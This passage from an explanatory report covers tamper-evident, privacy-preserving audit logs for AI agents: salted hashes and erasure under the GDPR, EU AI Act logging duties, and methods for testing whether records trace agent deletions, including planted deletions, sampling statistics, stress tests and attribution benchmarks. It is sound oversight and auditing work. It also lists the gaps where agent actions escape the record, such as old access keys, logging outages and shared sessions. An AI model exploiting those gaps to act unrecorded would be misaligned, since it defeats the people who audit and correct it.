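possible entries. An ordinary laptop can hash all of them in seconds and see which one matches. A secret 64-byte salt multiplies the number of guesses by $2^{512}$, which puts the search out of reach. But if the company deletes the request and leaves the salt where others can read it, they are back to 3.65 million guesses.

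The kind of keyed hash used in macaroons, $\mathrm{HMAC}(K, m)$, also prevents guessing. But if one key covers the whole log, identical requests produce identical values, so a reader can see that somebody asked for the same thing every Monday. The company also can't delete the key for Maria's entries alone, because all the other entries share it. A new salt for each entry avoids both problems.

The company could instead put encrypted text in the log and later delete the decryption key. PPC Land's *European data watchdog issues blockchain processing guidelines* quotes European regulators' warning that even perfect encryption will be "overtaken by time" if the record lasts indefinitely. A hash is safer if its salt is longer than the hash itself. Practically every possible request then has some salt that would produce $d$, so even unlimited computing power should not reveal which request was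 the real one.

None of this protects information that the company leaves readable in the entry. If the entry contains Maria's name, the name stays in the log after her request is deleted, so it belongs in the database too. The time is harder to hide because, as Kühlewind and Birkholz note, even an entry that contains only a hash reveals that an interaction took place at a certain time. The company could blur this by adding entries in hourly batches, but then a request made at 02:05 would not enter the log until 03:00, too late to prove that it came before a deletion at 02:13.

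### What an auditor can prove after erasure

With $m$ and $s$ gone, an auditor can still prove that the platform logged something before the deletion and that nobody has since changed the entry. If the record type and run identifier are still readable, the auditor also knows that the entry was a request and which run handled it. But the auditor can't prove what Maria asked for, and so can't tell from the record whether the deletion fell within her mandate.

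If the insurer received $m$ and $s$ during a claim and kept them, it can still prove what the text said years later by checking them against the log. The text alone proves nothing, because nobody can connect it to $d$ without the salt. This is a reason to give Maria her own copy of both, since her exact words may clear her.

People can also use privacy as an excuse to destroy evidence. The company should therefore suspend deletions during a dispute and log every deletion with the reason and the approver's role.

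### Whether the hash is still personal data

Under the GDPR, data is personal if it relates to someone who can be identified by means that anyone is reasonably likely to use. As long as the company holds Maria's request and the salt, it can link the hash $d$ to her, so $d$ is still personal data for the company. It may not be personal data for a witness or log operator who sees only $d$. In September 2025, the EU's Court of Justice held that pseudonymised data is not necessarily personal data for a recipient who has no realistic way to identify the person.

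The closest official guidance comes from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national data protection authorities. The EDPB finalised its *Guidelines on processing of personal data through blockchain technologies* on 7 July 2026. The guidelines concern blockchains, but erasing personal data from a company's append-only log poses the same difficulty.

According to PPC Land's *EDPB forces blockchain firms to avoid storing personal data on chain*, the guidelines describe the design above, in which a salted or keyed hash goes on the chain and the original and its salt or key are stored confidentially elsewhere. The EDPB cautions that a hash without a salt or key is generally not enough. It presents hashing as a way to reduce risk when personal data has to go on a blockchain, which suggests it does not think hashing alone exempts the data from data protection law.

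Once the company has deleted both the request and the salt, it has a strong argument that $d$ no longer relates to anyone identifiable. The argument fails if a copy survives or another field in the entry points to Maria, and even otherwise it is not guaranteed to succeed. The law firm Slaughter and May, in *EDPB finalises guidelines on GDPR and blockchain*, considers that the final guidelines leave several key areas uncertain. The EDPB's separate guidelines on anonymisation, which bear directly on this question, were still a draft in August, according to the law firm Gornitzky (2026).

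A company can reduce the privacy risk by keeping all its records for less time. It could start a new log each year and delete the old one when its retention period ends. Deletion is much harder on a public blockchain, and the EDPB prefers blockchains with controlled membership.

### What the EU AI Act requires

Privacy law pushes companies to delete records, while the AI Act sets a minimum retention period for some of them. Its logging duties apply only to high-risk systems. These are mainly systems for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and systems in products covered by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I, such as medical devices. An agent that deletes backups for a small software company is probably not high-risk, but one that screens job applicants would be.

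| Article | Who has the duty? | What must they do? |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | The provider, which develops the system | Build it so that it can log relevant events automatically throughout its lifetime |
| 19 | The provider | Keep the logs under its control for an appropriate period of at least six months |
| 26 | The deployer, which uses the system | Keep the logs under its control for an appropriate period of at least six months |

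The European Commission's *Article 12* counts events as relevant if they help to identify risks or substantial changes to the system, to monitor it after sale, or to monitor its operation. It specifies what to log only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from a camera against a database. Those systems must be able to log the start and end of each use, the database they searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. For all other systems, companies must work out what to log from the system's purpose and risks, according to the technical guide *Record-keeping*.

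Under *Article 19* (artificialintelligenceact.eu), the six-month retention minimum applies unless other law, in particular data protection law, provides otherwise. The minimum covers only logs that the AI system itself generates, so it may not cover CloudTrail's record of an agent's call.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed when these three articles apply but not their wording. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to Annex III systems, sixteen months later than planned, and from 2 August 2028 to Annex I systems. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. Developers often replace an agent's language model, and it isn't obvious whether that would count as a significant change.

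The Omnibus also lets the Commission limit Articles 12 and 19 for some Annex I products if other EU safety law gives equivalent protection. It does not amend the GDPR. A separate proposal would, but it was still under negotiation in summer 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

Article 12 of the EU AI Act has no rule on the integrity of logs, so an ordinary database can satisfy its wording. Article 19 adds only a duty to keep the logs. Vendors nevertheless often present tamper-evident logging as a requirement of the Act. TensorTrail's *EU AI Act Article 12*, for instance, offers "immutable audit traces", hash chains, Merkle roots and signatures as a way to comply with the article, which mentions none of them. A company might argue that the Act's general cybersecurity requirements imply some protection for logs, and future technical standards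 may require more. The chance of a dispute is a better reason to buy tamper-evident logging than compliance with the Act.

The content of the logs may be a bigger problem than their integrity. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that the usual logs of inputs, outputs and tool calls are not enough to comply when people and AI systems work together, because many serious failures come from poor delegation or oversight. This reading is not a legal ruling, but it fits Article 12's emphasis on identifying risks. If run 3 had been screening job applicants and had passed on the wrong criteria, a log that omitted the hand-over would miss the cause. Recording the hand-over would also put more information about the recruiter and the applicants in the log.

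### Who may read which part

Kühlewind and Birkholz suggest several ways to let an auditor link records without letting everyone else do so. One is to encrypt the job's identifier so that only a particular auditor can read it. The platform must produce a different encrypted value for each service, because a repeated value would itself be a shared identifier.

Another is to use *pairwise identifiers*, a different one for each service. The platform could compute them with a secret key:

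$$p_{\text{storage}} = \mathrm{HMAC}(K, \text{tr-4471} \,\|\, \text{storage})$$
$$p_{\text{mail}} = \mathrm{HMAC}(K, \text{tr-4471} \,\|\, \text{mail})$$

If the storage company and the mail provider compare logs, they will see no connection between these two values. An auditor who has $K$ and the original identifier can compute both values and join the records.

When a call leaves the company, a random reference can also replace the whole delegation chain, and not only Maria's name.

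*Selective disclosure* limits which fields a reader sees. The issuer computes a separate salted hash for each field and signs the list of hashes. SD-JWT, an IETF format for signed tokens, works this way. Maria's company could give its insurer the values and salts for the time, the backup and the run, and withhold her name. The insurer can check only the fields it receives against the signature. Two recipients of the same signed list can still tell from the identical signature that they have the same record. If that matters, the issuer needs to sign a separate version for each.

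| Choice | Who can link the records? | What does it cost in traceability? |
|---|---|---|
| One identifier for all services | Any services that compare logs | Nothing |
| Identifier encrypted for an auditor | The auditor and the platform | Services cannot trace a fault together without help |
| Pairwise identifiers | Whoever has the key and the original identifier | If the key is lost, investigators must fall back on times and content |
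| Random reference at the boundary | The company that issued it | Outsiders cannot see earlier actors, and the chain ends there if the company deletes its list |
| Selective disclosure | Readers who receive the linking fields | Readers cannot check withheld fields, which may include the one that matters |

For Maria's company, pairwise identifiers for outside services and a single identifier inside would probably be a reasonable compromise. Engineers could see the run, the backup and the result of each call, which is enough to fix most faults. The company could require an open investigation and a second person's approval before anyone reads Maria's requests, and it could log each access so that her manager can't browse them unnoticed.

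Each restriction also lets somebody block an investigation. If the developer of the agent platform holds the only copy of $K$, the storage company cannot connect its log to run 3 without help from the developer, who may be at fault. Leaving a copy of the key with an independent auditor avoids this problem. The auditor would use it only under conditions that all sides had agreed on in advance.

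## Testing whether a deployment's record holds up

Suppose Maria's company has changed its setup since it lost the backup. Its tokens name both the user and the run, a gateway logs every deletion, and an auditor has a copy of the key that links the records. The company's insurer wants to know whether anyone could trace the next lost backup. Design documents describe what the company meant to record. To find out what it does record, an evaluator has to take actions that really happened and try to trace them:

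1. Agree with the company on which actions count, such as every deletion of a backup, and on the share that must be traceable.
2. Have agents carry out known actions, and look for those actions in the record.
3. Pick changes in the storage system and trace each one back to a request.
4. Pick requests and trace each one forward to everything the agents changed.
5. Repeat the tracing under difficult conditions, such as a logging outage.

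The pass mark comes first because it is tempting, once the results are in, to settle for whatever they happen to be.

### Five separate measures

A questionnaire would ask whether logging is enabled, and the company could truthfully answer yes. Now suppose the evaluator has agents delete 200 dummy backups, with these invented results:

| Measure | What counts as a success | Deletions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
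| Recorded | The log has an entry with the right backup and outcome | 188 | 94% |
| Run | The record leads to the one run that made the call | 150 | 75% |
| User | The record leads to the one person the run was acting for | 176 | 88% |
| Permission | The record leads to the rules in force at that moment | 120 | 60% |
| Request | The record leads to the user's own words | 90 | 45% |

Each shortfall has a different cause. The user measure can be higher than the run measure if several of Maria's runs share one session. The permission measure may be low because nobody saved old versions of the access rules. An average of the five (72%) would not show these differences or what share of deletions pass every test. With these figures, that share could be anything from zero to 45%, so the evaluator should count it separately.

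Every share is calculated out of the 200 deletions that took place. If the evaluator divided by only the 188 recorded deletions, the run measure would rise to 80%, and the company could improve its score by losing the entries that are hardest to trace.

Nian and colleagues define similar measures with formulas. Their action coverage rate is

$$\text{ACR} = \frac{\text{relevant actions with at least one recorded field}}{\text{relevant actions}}.$$

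This is more lenient than the first row of the table, because an entry containing only the word "delete" would count. Their record fidelity measure compensates by averaging the share of necessary fields that survive in the recorded actions. For responsibility, they count an action only if the record contains the whole chain. A record that leads from run 7 to run 3 but not to Maria therefore scores the same as one that leads nowhere. That is a fair way to judge the record, but the score doesn't give much help to whoever has to fix it.

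They also measure the share of rules that an auditor can check from the record. Every rule counts equally, so if an auditor can check nine rules out of ten, the company scores 90%, even if the tenth rule covers production backups.

For the permission measure, the evaluator should check whether the agent had permission at the moment of each deletion, not at the start of the run. IETF's *Agent Auditing Architecture* (2026), the first version of Kühlewind and Birkholz's draft, points out that an agent's decisions can change its authorization in the middle of a job.

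A trace also has to be correct. With real deletions, the evaluator may be unable to tell a correct trace from a plausible wrong one, but with planted deletions the evaluator knows who made each one and why. The test should also include some planted deletions that the rules permit but nobody requested, for which the correct result is "no request found". An investigator who matches every deletion to Maria's latest message might do well on the ordinary cases but would fail all of these.

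### Backwards from effects, forwards from requests

To trace backwards, the evaluator starts in the storage system. Deleted backups can't be sampled directly, so the evaluator compares Monday's list of backups with Tuesday's and samples from those that have disappeared. Some will have expired on schedule, and the record should show that too. A backup that an agent created and deleted between the two lists won't appear on either, so the company may need to list its backups more than once a day.

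Tracing forwards starts from a request, such as Maria's message. The evaluator lists every change the record attributes to that request and compares the list with what happened in the storage system. If the record shows twelve deletions but thirteen backups are gone, one deletion has not been linked to the request. In a busy account, however, anyone could have deleted the thirteenth backup. The evaluator can avoid this ambiguity by running the request in a copy of the account with no other activity, so that every change must come from that request.

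The two directions reveal different failures. Working backwards, the evaluator can find a deletion that somebody made with a stray token and without a matching request. Working forwards, the evaluator may find that the agent also emailed a colleague, using a system nobody had thought to sample.

### Finding entries that do not exist

Sampling entries from a log can't show whether the log is complete, because an unrecorded deletion can't enter the sample. An evaluator who picks a thousand deletions from the log and looks them up in the same log will find all of them, even if half of the deletions that took place were never recorded.

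Proofs that nobody has altered the log don't solve this, since they cover only the entries that the agent's software wrote.

Planted actions solve the problem because the evaluator keeps a separate list of them. The log's operators should not see that list beforehand.

A second source can also reveal missing entries, as long as it doesn't get its information from the log. Suppose the company's log has 950 deletions for a month, the comparison of backup lists finds 960, and 912 deletions are in both. The log then has 912 of the 960 deletions that the lists revealed, or 95%. If the two sources miss deletions independently of each other, the true total is about

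$$\frac{950 \times 960}{912} = 1{,}000.$$

Together the two sources contain 998 different deletions, so about two are probably missing from both. Ecologists estimate the size of animal populations in the same way. The estimate of two is too low if the same deletions tend to be missing from both sources. For example, very short-lived backups may never appear in the daily lists, and the gateway may also handle them badly.

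### How many samples are enough

Suppose the evaluator picks $n$ real deletions at random and traces all of them successfully. If the true failure rate were $p$, the probability of such a clean result would be $(1-p)^n$. For a failure rate of 5% and 59 samples,

$$0.95^{59} \approx 0.0485.$$

If a record fails at least 5% of the time, the chance of drawing 59 samples without a failure is less than one in twenty. A clean set of 59 therefore supports a failure rate below 5% at 95% confidence. With 58 samples, the chance could be as high as 5.1%, just above the 5% limit. To support a rate below 1%, the evaluator needs 299 clean samples. In general, $n$ clean samples support a failure rate below approximately $3/n$.

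A single failure among the 59 samples means the claim is not supported. An evaluator who wants to allow for one failure can plan for 93 samples instead, but has to decide this before sampling begins. Adding samples after a failure until the result improves overstates the confidence level.

There are also five measures. If each conclusion has a 5% chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one error could be as high as 25%. Using 99% confidence for each measure lowers this to at most 5%, but the evaluator then needs 90 clean samples instead of 59.

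Once failures occur, an interval is more useful than a yes or no. In the invented test, the log contained 188 of the 200 planted deletions, so $\hat p = 0.94$. The Wilson interval, a standard formula for proportions, is

$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}},$$

where $z = 1.96$ for 95% confidence. With $n = 200$ it runs from 89.8% to 96.5%. If the company had agreed to record 99% of deletions, it has clearly failed. If it had agreed to 90%, the result is inconclusive, though only just, because the lower end is slightly below the mark.

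These calculations assume random, independent samples. Fifty-nine deletions by one run on one night are closer to a single sample, since a faulty run may lose the identifier every time. The evaluator should spread the sample over many runs and nights. If the company deletes only eighty backups a year, it is easier to check them all.

The planted deletions also have to resemble the real ones. Suppose the agents made 100 of the 200 through the gateway, which recorded all of them, and 100 with an old access key, of which the log contained 88. If only 1% of real deletions use the old key, the log should contain

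$$0.99 \times 100\% + 0.01 \times 88\% = 99.88\%$$

of real deletions, far more than the overall 94%. That figure should not reassure the insurer much, because an agent that has gone wrong may well be the one using the old key. It is better to report each route separately.

### Difficult conditions

A record can do well on an ordinary night and fail when something unusual happens. Six further tests cover the likeliest trouble:

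| Condition | What the evaluator does | Pass | What a failure shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two agents at once | Starts two runs for different users under one role, with ten deletions each in the same minute | The record links all twenty to the right run and user | The runs share a session or an identifier |
| A sub-agent | Has one run start another with a written instruction | The record names both runs in order and contains the instruction | The platform hides the hand-over, perhaps because both runs use one credential |
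| A revoked token | Revokes the token after six of twelve deletions | The service refuses later calls within the promised time, and the record shows the revocation and the refusals | The token still works, or nobody can tell which calls had authority |
| A changed policy | Edits the role's rules the next day, then asks why the service allowed the deletion | The investigator produces the earlier rules | The company keeps only its current rules |
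| An altered log | Edits, removes and reorders entries in a copy, including the last entry | The checking program accepts the original and rejects every altered copy | The program compares the log only with itself |
| A logging outage | Disconnects the log's storage for ten minutes while agents work | The gateway refuses deletions, or the record marks the gap and later lists what happened in it | The company cannot tell a quiet period from a lost one |

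In the test with two agents, an investigator who guessed the run for each of the twenty deletions would get them all right about once in a million attempts ($2^{20} = 1{,}048{,}576$). Getting about half right suggests that the record contains nothing to distinguish the runs.

The result of revoking a token depends on which token the evaluator revokes. If the evaluator revokes Maria's original token, a token that run 7 obtained in exchange for it may keep working until it expires. The company should have stated in advance how long that can take. An agent may also still be working after Maria logs out. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), in the report from the Singapore meeting on AI safety, advise organisations to decide whether the agent's credentials then expire, transfer to someone else or need fresh authorisation. The evaluator can log Maria out during a job and check whether the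 record matches the company's decision.

In one of the altered copies, the evaluator should recompute all the hashes after making the change. Only a comparison with a fingerprint stored outside the company will expose that change.

During the outage, the gateway might hold its entries in memory and write them to the log afterwards. This can still count as a pass, but those entries are weaker evidence because, as Nian and colleagues note, signing a record later cannot show that nobody changed it beforehand.

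Researchers have tried to work out which agent did what from the agents' output, for cases where the log entries are permanently lost. *When Only the Final Text Survives* (2026) tests a method that hides a statistical signal in each agent's choice of words. Nian and colleagues, who developed the method, report that it assigned 82% to 87% of the text to the right agent in tests with four to six agents. When they removed all the agents' names from the material, the figure fell to 22% to 24%, compared with about 4% at most for the other methods they tested. The company must build in the signal beforehand, and the method works only on text. It might show that run 7 wrote the report to run 3, but it can't show which run made a deletion, because a deletion contains no text.

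### Published standards and benchmarks

Several published standards have logging requirements, but these mostly concern whether logging exists. *AI Agent Logging*, a control in the Secure Controls Framework, a security checklist, requires that "mechanisms exist" to generate event logs for AI actions, which Maria's company would have satisfied on the night it lost the backup.

AIUC-1, a certification standard for AI agents, is more detailed. Its logging control, reproduced in myctrl.tools' *Log model activity*, is mandatory and has a twelve-month cycle. It requires companies to capture inputs, processing steps and outputs, and to set retention periods and access controls. The typical evidence is a screenshot of the logging code or configuration, or some example entries. A screenshot shows that somebody had configured logging, and an example entry shows that the log recorded at least one action.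 Neither shows what share of actions the log recorded, and the control doesn't require companies to report it.

The same control lists tamper protection, meant to make gaps and omissions detectable, as supplemental. However, Brian Kuan, who develops a logging tool for agents, told Help Net Security that AIUC-1 now requires tamper-evident logging. The copy of the standard on myctrl.tools is undated, so Kuan may be describing a different version. Either way, the suggested evidence, such as write-once storage or hashing, would not reveal an action that the software never logged. A customer who relies on a certificate should ask which agents, tools and model versions the audit covered, and could also ask for the results of a planted test.

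HITRUST, which certifies information security, leaves more room for such a test. Its draft requirement on AI logging calls for reviews, tests or audits to confirm that an organisation retains, protects and sanitizes its logs as its own policy demands. An assessor could use planted deletions for this if the policy requires every deletion to be recorded. The draft international standard ISO/IEC 24970 covers what should trigger a log entry (including users' requests and their outcomes), which information to record, and how third parties get access. An evaluator could draw on it for a list of fields to look for.

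The *Auditability Card* that Nian and colleagues propose comes closer to the five measures. Its six questions cover the actions recorded, the phases covered, the rules an auditor can check, the chain of responsibility, protection from changes, and what happens when logs are missing. The answers are descriptions, not measured shares. The card's highest level of integrity requires signed entries, but an operator with the signing key could still rewrite them. Nian and colleagues acknowledge that they have not audited a deployed system from end to end, and they offer no guidance on what scores are good enough.

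*Auditing Agent Actions through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues, 2026) measures how well software can do the tracing. Its benchmark, A³Bench, contains 1,396 questions about agents' actions in seven domains. When an agent cancels a flight, for instance, the questions might be which policy justified the cancellation and where the reservation number came from. Other questions are about how a failure spread or where unsafe behaviour originated.

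In their own system, three small models rank the earlier steps in the agent's history by relevance to the question. If all three put the same step first, the system returns that step. Otherwise, another model chooses from the top three steps in each ranking. On held-out questions, the system found the right source 64.5% of the time, compared with 60.4% for the best frontier model they tested.

Every question in A³Bench has its answer somewhere in the visible history, so the benchmark does not test what happens when a record is missing. Software that automated the acceptance test with the 64.5% accuracy measured on the benchmark would get about 21 of 59 traces wrong, even if the company's record were perfect. An evaluator can use the software to suggest where to look, but should count a trace as successful only when the identifiers match.
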